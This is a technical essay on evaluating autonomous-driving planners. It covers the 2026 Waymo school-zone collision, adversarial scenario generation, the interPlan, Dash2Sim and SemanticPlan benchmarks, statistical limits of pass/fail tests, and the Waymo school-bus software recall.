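At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary notice from the US accident investigators, describes the collision. The car was empty, having just dropped off a passenger, and was travelling at 17 mph. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite direction, then crossed quickly between that car and the large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo braked but hit her with its right front corner. She reported minor injuries.

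Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. In the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo does not give the model's reaction time or the distance at which the girl became visible.

The speeds still allow a rough check. At a constant braking rate, braking distance is proportional to the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds. This is 17² − 6² = 253 for the Waymo and 17² − 14² = 93 for the modelled human, so the human would have braked over about 37% of the Waymo's braking distance. If both braked at 8 m/s², the human would have started about two metres later, or a quarter of a second at 17 mph, which is a plausible difference between a computer and an attentive driver.

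By the same calculation, a car travelling at 15 mph that started braking at the same place would have stopped just short of the girl, since 15² is 225, which is less than 253. The girl would also have been a little further across the road by the time a slower car arrived. According to the NTSB, the limit at the scene was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

The Washington Times (2026) reports that a crossing guard, several other children and double-parked cars were nearby. NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given that it was near a school at drop-off time. Waymo's comparison does not test this, because its modelled human also arrives at 17 mph. The company used its older model here, but a model of how a careful driver approaches a school would fit the question better.

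The NTSB's notice, dated 3 March 2026, gives neither an impact speed nor a probable cause.

### Fixing the attack before the ego vehicle responds

An engineer who generates a dangerous scenario can build in an escape from the start. Zeng and colleagues write each scenario in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. For a car that brakes in front of the ego vehicle, one condition is

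$$\mathbf{F}_{[0.8,\,2]}\;\mathbf{G}_{[0,\,1]}\ \big(\text{acceleration of the attacker} < -3.5\ \text{m/s}^2\big)$$

$\mathbf{F}$ means "at some time in this interval" and $\mathbf{G}$ means "throughout this interval". Between 0.8 and 2 seconds into the scenario, the attacker must therefore begin at least one second of braking harder than 3.5 m/s². Software can also calculate by how much a scenario meets or misses the condition. An attacker that brakes at 3.0 m/s² misses it by 0.5 m/s², and an optimisation algorithm can use this difference to determine which way to change the braking.

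The method edits an existing five-second scene in which the ego vehicle does not cause a collision:

1. The algorithm keeps the ego vehicle on its original path and changes the attacker's movement as little as possible until the attack meets its conditions. For a braking car, the ego vehicle must be on course to hit it unless it reacts.
2. It finds the attack's onset, the earliest moment at which a driver could notice it. Here, this is when the attacker starts to brake harder than 2 m/s² for at least 0.4 seconds.
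3. It fixes the attacker's path. The ego vehicle stays on its original path until 0.6 seconds after the onset, and the algorithm then makes the smallest change that keeps it in its lane, on the road and at least 0.5 metres behind the attacker.
4. A checker tests every condition exactly and accepts the scenario only if all of them hold.

Each condition belongs to one vehicle, and the algorithm may move only that vehicle to meet it. For example, the condition "stay 0.5 metres behind the attacker" belongs to the ego vehicle, so the algorithm cannot meet it by moving the attacker away.

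Zeng and colleagues compared versions of the method on 400 cut-ins and braking cases from nuScenes and CommonRoad, a collection of recorded and constructed traffic scenes. Separate software classified each result as valid if the attack took place and the ego vehicle could avoid it.

| Version | Valid scenarios |
|---|---|
| Full method | 71% |
| Algorithm solves attack and response together | 66% |
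| Each condition may move either vehicle | 1% |
| Hand-written objective with tuned weights | 57% |

When the algorithm solves the attack and the response together, it makes the attacker brake harder as the ego vehicle slows, because slowing widens the gap and makes the cut-in less dangerous. In 41% of these cut-ins, the attacker would have collided with an ego vehicle that did not react, compared with at most 1% under the full method. The engineer had specified an unsafe gap, not a collision. All the scenarios that the checker accepted were still avoidable, so solving the two in order mainly preserves the specified kind of danger.

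Letting conditions move either vehicle weakens the attack far more, because the easiest way to keep the ego vehicle safe is then to undo the attack. The attacker ends up at most 2 to 4 metres from its original path, instead of 14 to 19.

The algorithm plans the ego vehicle's response knowing how the attacker will move later, the same hindsight problem as in CriticalScenes. Zeng and colleagues therefore repeated all 284 valid scenarios with a simple driver that continues as before until 0.6 seconds after the onset and then brakes in its lane. It avoided a collision every time and never needed to brake harder than 2.0 m/s². Its delay is about half that of the competent driver in Regulation 157, so the result does not prove that the slower driver would also have avoided every crash.

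The attacking vehicles are less realistic than ordinary traffic. The Wasserstein distance between their accelerations and those in recorded driving is 0.89 m/s² on nuScenes and 1.08 m/s² on CommonRoad, compared with 0.15 and 0.10 between two random halves of the recordings. Some difference is inevitable because an attack isn't typical driving, but Zeng and colleagues limit it by bounding the vehicles' motion and keeping the edits small.

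The method also works much better for some kinds of danger than for others. When a language model wrote the specifications from verbal descriptions, the system produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 pre-crash types tested, but four of those 11 had only one success. For a car that turns left across the ego vehicle's path, even the hand-written specification succeeded in only 13% of attempts on nuScenes and at most 2% on CommonRoad.

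### How planners did when they could have avoided the crash

Zeng and colleagues ran two learned planners on 100 valid scenarios from each dataset and on the unedited originals. A run failed if the planner caused a collision or left the drivable area.

| Dataset | Planner | Failures in originals | Failures in generated scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Diffusion Planner | 0% | 6% |
| nuScenes | Flow Planner | 2% | 17% |
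| CommonRoad | Diffusion Planner | 3% | 13% |
| CommonRoad | Flow Planner | 4% | 18% |

Almost all the additional failures were at-fault collisions with the attacker. The CommonRoad originals contain Diffusion Planner's own plans, and Zeng and colleagues had discarded those that crashed or left the road, which partly explains the low failure rates there.

Most of these scenarios require only gentle braking. Zeng and colleagues made the braking cases harder by having the lead car brake to a stop. They also required that, when the ego vehicle may first react, it would need to brake at more than 4 m/s² to stop behind the lead car at a safety distance. Merely avoiding contact takes less than this. On nuScenes, the median braking needed rose from 0.5 to 2.0 m/s², and the hardest scenario needed 4.0. The failure rates in braking scenarios changed as follows:

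| Dataset | Planner | Milder generated braking | Harder generated braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Diffusion Planner | 8% | 11% |
| nuScenes | Flow Planner | 13% | 42% |
| CommonRoad | Diffusion Planner | 9% | 28% |
| CommonRoad | Flow Planner | 14% | 57% |

All these scenarios are avoidable by the judges' standard, so the increase reflects a real weakness in the planners. But the percentages are not real-world crash rates, because the engineer chooses how hard the lead car brakes.

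Zeng and colleagues also retrained Diffusion Planner to imitate the ego vehicle's safe responses in generated scenarios. Its failure rate on critical test scenarios fell from 36.8% to 34.0%, or to 26.7% when the responses also had to keep a time gap of 1.5 seconds to the attacker. With scenarios from the hand-written objective and a similar time gap, it fell to 21.7%. The improvement thus depended more on how much distance the planner learned to keep than on which method generated the attacks. The added caution also reduced the planner's progress relative to the recorded driver by about four percentage points in harmless versions of the same scenes.

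## How planner scores change in rare and interactive scenarios

A planner that keeps larger gaps crashes less often but makes slower progress, so a benchmark has to weigh safety against progress. The weighting matters most in rare and interactive scenarios, because a planner can often avoid danger in them by never attempting the manoeuvre.

### How nuPlan weighs crashes against comfort

In nuPlan, an at-fault collision reduces a run's score to zero, while discomfort and slow progress only lower its weighted average. The benchmark score is the mean over all scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 100.

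This mean can rank a dangerous planner above a safe one. Suppose one planner drives perfectly in 88 of 100 runs and causes a collision in the other 12, so it scores 88. Another planner never causes a collision but brakes too hard for comfort in every run, and it scores 87.5.

Researchers often report results on Val14, a set of 1,118 mostly ordinary scenarios. The 51 low scores in the earlier audit came from this set. A planner can do well on Val14 by following its lane. PDM-Closed scores 92 even though it cannot change lanes.

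### How interPlan builds harder scenarios

Hallgarten and colleagues designed interPlan to test what lane-following cannot solve. They took recorded nuPlan scenes, left the ego vehicle's starting state unchanged, and added obstacles, people or a new destination. The benchmark has ten scenarios of each of eight types:

| Type | What the planner faces |
|---|---|
| Construction zone | Traffic cones block the lane |
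| Accident site | Crashed cars block the lane |
| Jaywalking | Pedestrians step out as the ego vehicle approaches, for example at a bus stop |
| Nudging | The ego vehicle has to steer slightly around a parked vehicle |
| Overtaking | The only way past a parked vehicle is through the oncoming lane |
| Lane change, low traffic | The destination requires lane changes, with other cars up to 100 m apart |
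| Lane change, medium traffic | The same, with cars up to 50 m apart |
| Lane change, high traffic | The same, with cars up to 33 m apart |

The weighted average score now includes the share of required lane changes that the planner completed, and a planner that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero. In the overtaking and accident scenarios, the ego vehicle may use the oncoming lane without a penalty.

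The 30 lane changes depend most on how other drivers respond. Cones and crashed cars are rare in the training data, but they don't react. The overall score therefore combines performance in rare scenarios with performance in interactive ones.

### The 2024 results

All the planners that learned from data had trained only on ordinary nuPlan scenarios. Every planner's score fell, most steeply for some of the learned ones:

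| Planner | Type | Val14 (rank) | interPlan (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 (1) | 42 (1) |
| IDM | Rules | 77 (2) | 31 (2=) |
| IDM+MOBIL | Rules | 75 (3=) | 31 (2=) |
| GameFormer | Learned | 75 (3=) | 11 (6) |
| DTPP | Learned | 73 (5) | 25 (4=) |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 (6) | 10 (7) |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 (7) | 25 (4=) |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 (8) | 4 (8) |

The first and last places stayed the same, but GameFormer fell from joint third to sixth. It left the drivable area in 70% of the lane-change scenarios. PDM-Open rose from seventh to joint fourth, even though it ignores other vehicles and avoided a collision in only 43% of the lane changes. Its one successful overtake happened because it failed to follow a curve in its own lane.

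Hallgarten and colleagues found the lowest scores among planners that output a path directly. DTPP, which uses a learned cost function to choose among feasible candidate paths, did better. The researchers also tried a hybrid in which a language model selects a manoeuvre, such as "merge left", and PDM-Closed carries it out. The hybrid scored 53 with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama, 48 with the 13-billion version and 40 with GPT-3.5. It often switched between overtaking and waiting, and ended up stuck behind the obstacle.

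### A perfect collision record without reaching the goal

PDM-Closed never collided in the 30 lane-change scenarios, so it would look perfectly safe if judged only by collisions, but it also never reached the goal lane. It still scored 62 at each of the three traffic densities, and those scores account for 23 of its 42 points on the whole benchmark.

IDM+MOBIL adds a rule for safe lane changes to the Intelligent Driver Model. It reached the goal lane 52% of the time, more often than any other planner in the 2024 comparison, but 20% of its runs ended in a collision. Some of these collisions happened because a car approaching from behind did not brake as the planner had predicted. Its average score over the three traffic densities was 54, eight points below that of the planner that never tried to change lanes.

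The scoring doesn't always favour caution, however. Suppose a planner that stays in its lane scores 62, while another always attempts the lane change and scores 100 if it succeeds and 0 if it crashes. The second planner has the higher average if it succeeds in more than 62% of its attempts, so it could crash in over a third of them and still rank first. Engineers therefore need to see both the collision rate and the completion rate.

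PDM-Closed also shows that a good collision record in one kind of scenario may not carry over to another. With jaywalking pedestrians it scored 48, compared with 66 for plain IDM, because it looks only two seconds ahead when it compares speeds. In two scenarios, the collision was unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within that horizon. In another, the planner swerved around the pedestrians at high speed instead of stopping.

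### Higher scores in 2026

By 2026, a rule-based planner had reached 72 on interPlan. Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, built it by extending PDM-Closed. Their planner, RAD, makes the following changes:

- It recalculates the available routes at every time step, whereas PDM-Closed fixes them at the start.
- It considers neighbouring lanes, including oncoming ones.
- It adds a set of typical trajectories from recorded driving to its candidates.
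- It favours trajectories that end closer to the destination.
- When something blocks the way, it reduces the penalties for leaving the drivable area or driving against traffic.

The same team's learned planner, LAD, uses a small language model to choose a trajectory and can explain its choice in a few words. It scored 40 alone and 74 when combined with RAD. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many supposedly hard scenarios mainly require better lane changing, and that language-based reasoning helps with the rest.

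The first conclusion is convincing for PDM-Closed, since a few added rules raised its score by 30 points. But those rules address the kinds of obstacles in interPlan, and the team had checked them on other interPlan scenarios, so the score of 72 is weak evidence that rules can handle situations their designers did not foresee. The case for language is weaker still, because a two-point difference on an 80-scenario benchmark is less than the full score for two scenarios.

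Mosaic, which chooses at each step between PDM-Closed and the hybrid planner FlowDrive*, scored 54. Le Large and colleagues highlight the accident scenarios, where Mosaic scored 30 and each of the two planners scored zero alone. Switching between the planners sometimes got the car past an obstacle that had stopped it when either planner ran alone.

More than half of Mosaic's ten-point gain over FlowDrive* came from lane changes in medium and high traffic, where FlowDrive* scored 41 and 39 and Mosaic scored 62 and 63. PDM-Closed gets almost the same scores as Mosaic by staying in its lane, so Mosaic probably made much of its gain by attempting fewer lane changes.

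| Planner | Type | Val14, reactive traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 42 |
| FlowDrive* | Hybrid | 93.0 | 44 |
| Mosaic | Hybrid | 94.2 | 54 |
| LAD | Learned | 78.4 | 40 |
| RAD | Rules | 92.3 | 72 |
| RAD-LAD | Hybrid | 92.4 | 74 |

The interPlan scores from the two teams seem comparable, because both obtained 41 to 43 for PDM-Closed. Mosaic leads RAD-LAD by about two points on Val14 but trails it by 20 on interPlan, so a small lead in ordinary driving is weak evidence of how planners will compare in rare scenarios.

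Small score differences on Val14 may not come from the planner. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced the controller that steers the car along LAD's trajectory, LAD's score rose from 78.4 to 82.5. Their comparison with human driving mixes test protocols. On a set of scenarios that are hard for PDM-Closed, they report that RAD scored 5.4 points and PDM-Closed 10.8 points below the recorded human drives. But the planners drove in reactive traffic, while the human score of 86 comes from replayed traffic. In reactive IDM traffic, the same recorded drives score about 69, below both planners.

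### Work zones: rare layouts with little interaction

Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026), in *Dash2Sim*, tested planners on roadworks, which are hard to find in the recordings of test fleets. They converted dashcam videos from 17 US cities into nuPlan scenarios:

1. The software matches the video with nearby Google Street View images whose positions are known. This gives the car's path in metres.
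2. It detects the vehicles, cones and barriers in the video, tracks them and places them in three dimensions.
3. It adds a road map from OpenStreetMap and replays the driver's path in the simulator. A scenario passes if this replay scores above 90, because the drivers in these videos caused no incidents and a low score therefore suggests an error in the reconstruction.

Of the 4,244 reconstructed scenes, 2,201 passed. In the tests, only lanes close to the human driver's route counted as drivable, because cones often direct traffic out of its usual lane. None of the planners below had been trained on roadworks.

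| Planner | Type | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic | No moving traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Learned | 17.7 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 24.0 | 31.3 | 32.2 |
| PLUTO | Learned | 32.7 | 40.3 | 31.0 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 53.0 | 53.7 | 56.4 |
| PLUTO with rules | Hybrid | 57.5 | 59.7 | 62.2 |

In replayed traffic, PDM-Closed beat the purely learned planners by 20 to 35 points. Removing all moving road users changed four of the five scores by less than five points. Diffusion Planner's score rose by eight, but it still hit objects such as cones and barriers in 36% of the runs. The main difficulty was the unfamiliar road layout.

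Interaction may still matter in real work zones, because these tests contained little of it. Neither the replayed cars nor the IDM cars can negotiate over a narrow gap or obey a worker directing traffic. The filter probably also removed some tense encounters, because nuPlan gives low scores to hard braking and near misses even when the driver handles them well. The experiment does show that the planners fail before any difficult interaction begins.

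The scores also depend on the definition of the drivable area. If every mapped lane counts as drivable, the score of PDM-Closed rises from 53.0 to 57.4 and that of the hybrid version of PLUTO from 57.5 to 68.8. The planners therefore lost some of their original points by driving in a lane that the roadworks had closed or that the human driver had left.

PlanTF scored low mainly because it was needlessly cautious. It did well at avoiding collisions, keeping a safe time to collision and staying in the drivable area, but it barely moved along the route. Training on work-zone recordings made it drive further. With data from all 17 cities, it scored about the same as Diffusion Planner without that training, and data from ten cities produced most of the gain. It still scored far below PDM-Closed.

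### Road users that follow instructions

*Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces another benchmark, SemanticPlan, which covers unusual human behaviour. A language model controls pedestrians and drivers in nuPlan scenes. Each of these agents receives an instruction in ordinary language and chooses an action every two seconds, which the simulator converts into physically plausible movement. The benchmark has more than 230 scenarios of over 50 types. For example, people dash across the road to catch a bus, or fallen bicycles block the pavement and force pedestrians towards the traffic.

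One part of the benchmark measures collisions and progress:

| Planner | Overall | Safety | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | 0.651 | 0.774 | 0.856 |
| PDM-Closed | 0.644 | 0.767 | 0.855 |
| PLUTO | 0.616 | 0.664 | 0.924 |
| IDM | 0.409 | 0.507 | 0.818 |
| PlanTF | 0.380 | 0.459 | 0.861 |
| Diffusion Planner | 0.373 | 0.425 | 0.935 |
| GC-PGP | 0.258 | 0.432 | 0.604 |
| Urban Driver | 0.242 | 0.301 | 0.890 |

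Diffusion Planner made the most progress but had the second-lowest safety score. Driving slowly did not guarantee safety, since GC-PGP made the least progress and was still less safe than five other planners.

The simulation behind these scores is less interactive than the method's name suggests, because Gu and colleagues saved computing time by generating the pedestrians' movements in advance and replaying them for every planner. The simulated pedestrians also average about 2 m/s, twice the speed in nuPlan's recordings, although someone running for a bus should be faster than an average pedestrian.

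In the other part, the agents do respond during the test. The planner has to obey a traffic officer, stay out of certain areas, or decide whether to sound the horn. Evaluating one planner takes about 15 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for the collision scenarios. Gu and colleagues added a language model to IDM to make these decisions, then tested a version that could also order the car to stop. In the scenarios without horn decisions, the option to stop reduced the average penalty from 0.561 to 0.146 but also reduced progress from 0.600 to 0.395. The overall score fell from 0.389 to 0.309, while IDM alone scored 0.353.

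### Training against difficult traffic

A planner trained on dangerous scenarios may learn only to handle the generator that produced them. An independently built benchmark is a better test of whether the skill transfers. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *World Models as Adversaries* with Plan-R1, a learned planner that also contains a model of how other road users move.

They first trained this traffic model to create difficult situations for the planner, using at most two road users at a time as attackers. To measure each attacker's contribution, they replaced its behaviour with normal driving and recorded how much better the planner did. They then froze the traffic model and trained the planner against it, giving extra weight to attacks that the planner handled worse than before training. The training objective also penalised any decline in the planner's performance in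 normal traffic.

| Test set | Builder | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterPlan10 | Hallgarten and colleagues | 40.95 | 45.92 |
| Full InterPlan | Hallgarten and colleagues | 56.64 | 58.74 |
| InterPlan-LongTail | Nie and colleagues | 34.89 | 40.70 |

InterPlan10 appears to be the 80-scenario benchmark described above, since PDM-Closed scores 41.8 on it. PDM-Closed scores 69.6 on the full set, so results from that set are not comparable with Mosaic's 54 or RAD-LAD's 74.

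The five-point gain on InterPlan10 is the best evidence that the training transfers, because a different team designed those scenarios two years earlier. The gain is still small compared with the 30 points that RAD's new rules added to PDM-Closed.

Nie and colleagues built InterPlan-LongTail themselves, using interPlan's tools. It places eight kinds of pedestrian encounter in each of ten recorded scenes, for a total of 80 scenarios. They left out cones and stopped vehicles so that a planner could not fail just because the road was blocked. The trained planner improved in seven of the eight kinds of encounter, but its score of 40.7 was still below PDM-Closed's 45.9.

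More than half of the improvement on InterPlan-LongTail came from three kinds of encounter that differ only in how the surrounding cars behave. In each, a pedestrian crosses close in front of an ego vehicle driving straight. Plan-R1 scored exactly 33.30 in all three, so the surrounding cars probably did not affect its score. For that planner, these 30 scenarios are little more than ten situations, each counted three times.

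The training did not make the planner worse in ordinary driving. Its score on a random set of nuPlan scenarios with reactive traffic rose from 90.0 to 90.7. When the planner was trained without the penalty for getting worse in normal traffic, that score fell to 88.6, while the score on a hard set stayed about the same, so testing only on the hard set would have missed the decline. Zeng and colleagues' retraining had a similar trade-off, reducing both failures and progress.

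Nie and colleagues also tested seven planners with the trained traffic model. The planners scored 1.3 to 4.2 points lower than in normal simulated traffic, but their ranking did not change. Scores for progress and time to collision fell most, while PDM-Closed caused slightly fewer collisions. The new layouts and destinations in interPlan changed the planners' scores much more.

### Whether the standard benchmarks are saturated

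A benchmark is saturated when good planners score so close to its maximum that it can no longer separate them. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* that the standard driving benchmarks are saturated, and that planners can now score highly on them despite behaving dangerously in rare scenes.

Mosaic's results on Val14 support the first part of this argument. In replayed traffic it scores 95.6, while the recorded human drivers score 93.5. In reactive traffic it caused 16 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, according to nuPlan's rules. Le Large and colleagues examined all 16 and found that no planner could have avoided ten of them, because the ego vehicle started too close to a collision or the recording contained false objects. In two more, the other vehicle was at fault. Developers could learn something about the planner from the remaining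 four.

Most of the points Mosaic loses have little to do with crashes. Its 17 runs that scored zero account for 1.5 points, and partial deductions for things like discomfort and slow progress account for another 4.3. Two leading planners can therefore differ by a point on Val14 without any difference in safety.

Sun and colleagues used 151 unusual scenes from a Waymo dataset to find failures that such scores miss. They showed people the planned trajectory next to an expert driver's and asked whether the difference introduced an additional threat. Their 32 categories of threat come from California's driver handbook. By this standard, 65% of the trajectories from the planner Poutine and 51% of those from RAP were worse than the expert's, although Poutine had the smaller average displacement from the expert's path.

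The annotators judged planned paths that were never driven, so the planners had no chance to correct themselves in the next cycle, and these percentages are not crash rates. About half of the flagged trajectories were categorized as low-quality driving. The annotators found a collision threat in 17% of Poutine's trajectories and 9% of RAP's, and both rates are still far too high for a car on the road.

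Sun and colleagues also object that standard scores do not identify scenes that are hard for all planners. On NAVSIM, a benchmark in which other traffic does not react, the scenes where two planners scored zero overlapped by only 17% to 44%. With the threat labels Sun and colleagues developed, the overlap was 73%. But these labels mark more than half of all scenes as failures, so some of that overlap is expected by chance. If two planners failed at random in 65% and 51% of the scenes, their failures would overlap by 40%.

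Planners with different weaknesses would also produce a low overlap. Diffusion Planner drives into cones that PDM-Closed avoids, while PDM-Closed waits behind wrecks that RAD can drive around. A test set limited to scenes that every planner fails would leave out many of these cases.

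## What a test result supports about robustness

The choice of scenarios also limits what an engineer can conclude from a result. A crash, a record without crashes, an estimated crash rate and a better result than another planner's each support a different claim about robustness. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide examples of the first three in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They tested Autoware.Universe, the latest version of the open-source Autoware software, at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, and mostly in a simulated copy of it.

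The assessment has two parts. The Behavioral Competency Test, called the Driver Licensing Test in a 2025 version of the study, puts the planner through fixed cases for 14 skills, such as responding to a cut-in. In the Driving Intelligence Test, the planner drives laps through simulated traffic, and its crash rate is estimated from its crashes using importance sampling.

### A failure

If a planner crashes when another driver behaves in some way $b$, its worst-case robustness is zero for every set of behaviours that contains $b$, however many other tests it passes. This conclusion holds for the software version and simulator used in the test, and it counts against the planner only if the behaviour is realistic and the crash was avoidable.

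Autoware failed eight of the 14 competencies, but this result doesn't measure how often the planner would fail on the road. Its collision percentages correspond to 7 collisions in 273 runs of an unprotected left turn and 78 in 99 runs with a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Both competencies count as failed despite this difference, and neither percentage is a road crash rate.

A planner can also pass a test by chance. Autoware doesn't always behave the same way in the same situation, so Liu and colleagues ran each case three times and counted the case as a failure if any run ended in a collision. A planner that crashes in a particular case one time in five would still pass all three runs 51% of the time.

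Some faults appear only in narrow conditions. On a small roundabout, an entering car encroached slightly on Autoware's path, and Autoware replanned and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position. The developers found a fix after Liu and colleagues reported the problem, so a single failure can be useful even when nobody knows how often it occurs.

A failure that happens in ordinary driving, without anyone searching for it, gives some indication of how often such failures happen. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after one Waymo passed a stopped school bus. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

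### No failure in a fixed set

Suppose an engineer draws $n$ tests at random and the planner passes them all. By the same reasoning as for miles without a death, the highest failure rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Random tests, all passed | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 36 | 8.0% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

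Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 on the Mcity track. It passed all ten cases, five in which a dummy car turned left across its path and five in which a child dummy crossed the road. Even if these cases had been drawn at random, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of 26% over the two situations together, or 45% in either one. Liu and colleagues present the track tests as a demonstration of the method and draw no conclusion about Tesla's overall safety.

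The researchers included at least one case from each risk level, so the ten cases were not a random sample and the bounds don't apply to real driving. On the road, the car may fail far less often than 26% of the time if the cases were harder than most real encounters, or more often if they left out a common kind of encounter. The same applies to a perfect record on an 80-scenario benchmark.

A clean record also gives no evidence of how a planner handles changes in anything the tests hold constant. Autoware passed all 36 cut-in cases, which varied the gap and the speed difference, but the other car kept a constant speed in every case. The planner from the earlier 20-metre cut-in would pass such a test, and no number of constant-speed cases would reveal that it crashes when the other car brakes at 4 m/s².

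In Part I of the study, Liu and colleagues sort cases by how hard the ego vehicle has to brake, compared with human drivers in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. They exclude trivial cases and those that demand more than the recorded drivers managed, then sample the riskiest of the remaining cases most densely. If the planner passes every sampled case, they certify the skill being tested at 95% confidence.

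That figure depends on the assumption that a planner that passes one case will also pass its neighbours, with a smaller neighbourhood for riskier cases. In the cut-in example, Liu and colleagues set the probability of a hidden failure inside a neighbourhood to zero. Taken literally, their formula then gives 100% confidence after a single passed test, because it covers only the neighbourhoods of tested cases. The 95% is therefore not a statistical confidence level like the one in the table above. Autoware's roundabout fault is a good reason to doubt the assumption, since a small change in the cars' positions determined whether Autoware drove on or got stuck.

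A planner can also pass a test while driving badly. Autoware overreacted in 81% of the cut-in runs, but no vehicle was following it, so this could not cause a rear-end collision. Liu and colleagues assess caution separately from collisions for this reason, and warn that braking earlier or harder than other drivers expect can cause such collisions.

### A weighted crash rate

Autoware drove about 3,500 laps in the Driving Intelligence Test. Liu and colleagues estimate that Autoware would crash once every 332 miles. Human drivers in Michigan crash about once every 333,000 miles.

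A weighted crash rate supports a claim about average robustness over one distribution, in this case simulated urban traffic at Mcity with 30 mph speed limits, daylight and good weather. Autoware received the true positions of all other road users, so the rate excludes perception errors. It therefore measures the planner better than it measures a complete car, which would probably crash more often.

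The traffic model tries to include distracted drivers, which most simulators lack. Each simulated driver has a small probability of temporarily overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the probabilities of different human errors, by at most a factor of two in each round, until the mix of crash types resembles the real one. The simulated drivers crash $2.93 \times 10^{-6}$ times per mile, within about 2% of the real figure. Liu and colleagues used crash statistics to calibrate the model, so this agreement is limited evidence that the model is realistic. The agreement also concerns crashes between simulated human drivers, so it is weak evidence of how real people would respond to a car that brakes unlike a human.

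Doubts about how dangerous the simulated traffic is hardly affect the result for Autoware, which would still crash about 100 times as often as a human if that traffic were ten times too dangerous. They could change the result for a planner close to human performance. An estimated crash rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$ is a third below the human rate, but the advantage disappears if real traffic is 1.5 times as dangerous for that planner as the simulation.

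### A higher score than a rival planner

A benchmark score is an average over scenario types, so the ranking can depend on how many scenarios of each type the benchmark contains. If type $k$ makes up a share $f_k$ of the tests, and planners A and B fail in shares $a_k$ and $b_k$ of them, the difference between their overall failure rates is

$$\sum_k f_k\,(a_k - b_k)$$

Suppose planner A crashes in 2% of cut-ins and 20% of pedestrian crossings, while planner B crashes in 8% and 5%.

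| Test set | Planner A | Planner B | Safer planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half cut-ins, half crossings | 11.0% | 6.5% | B |
| 90% cut-ins, 10% crossings | 3.8% | 7.7% | A |

The ranking reverses when cut-ins make up 71% of the tests, and each ranking is correct for its own mixture. The first row shows only that B crashes less often when the two types are equally common. An engineer who wants to know which planner is safer on a motorway or outside a school needs separate results for each type.

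The interPlan rankings could reverse in this way. PDM-Closed scores 42 overall and the plain Intelligent Driver Model scores 31, but in scenarios with jaywalking pedestrians, which make up one eighth of the benchmark, PDM-Closed scores 48 and the Intelligent Driver Model 66. Across the other seven scenario types, PDM-Closed averages about 41 and the Intelligent Driver Model about 26. The Intelligent Driver Model would therefore score higher overall if jaywalking scenarios made up more than about 46% of the benchmark.

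If PDM-Closed had been better in all eight scenario types, it would have kept its lead no matter how common each type was. It could still have lost that lead if the scenarios within a type had changed, for example if pedestrians had stepped out later.

A small test set adds uncertainty due to chance. Suppose planner A fails 12 of 80 scenarios and planner B fails 6, including four that A also fails. The comparison then depends on the ten scenarios that only one planner failed, eight for A and two for B. If each planner were equally likely to be the one that fails, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. B's lower failure count is therefore only weak evidence that it is better, even on the benchmark's own mix of scenarios.

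### Tuning to a known test set

A good result becomes less informative once developers use the same scenarios to choose between versions. Suppose a team builds 50 versions of a planner, all with a true failure rate of 5%, and runs each on the same 80 randomly drawn scenarios. Any one version has a 1.7% chance of passing all 80. If the versions fail in unrelated scenarios, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 56%. The team would naturally release that version, and the zero-failure bound would put its failure rate below 3.7%, although the true rate is still 5%.

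Real versions of a planner share most of their code, so their failures overlap and luck affects the results less. But developers study the failed scenarios and repair the planner until it passes them. A rerun then shows that the repair works in those scenarios. To learn whether it works in others, the team needs scenarios it has not used during development.

The Driving Intelligence Test randomises the other cars' starting positions and behaviour on every lap, which makes it harder to tune a planner to the test. But Autoware always drove the same route, so a developer could still tune a planner to that route's roundabouts and junctions.

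### A software update and the school buses

In Texas, drivers have to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing, and stay stopped until it has finished. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed and then drove on too early.

Waymo traced this to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. The software already had a feature to stop cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, that feature sometimes classified the waiting car as an obstruction, and the car moved off. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the update, so a pass by an earlier version, though correct, would have given no assurance about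 the new one.

Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a recall query to determine whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the incidents occurred after the date Waymo gave for completing the installation. NHTSA has not established why.

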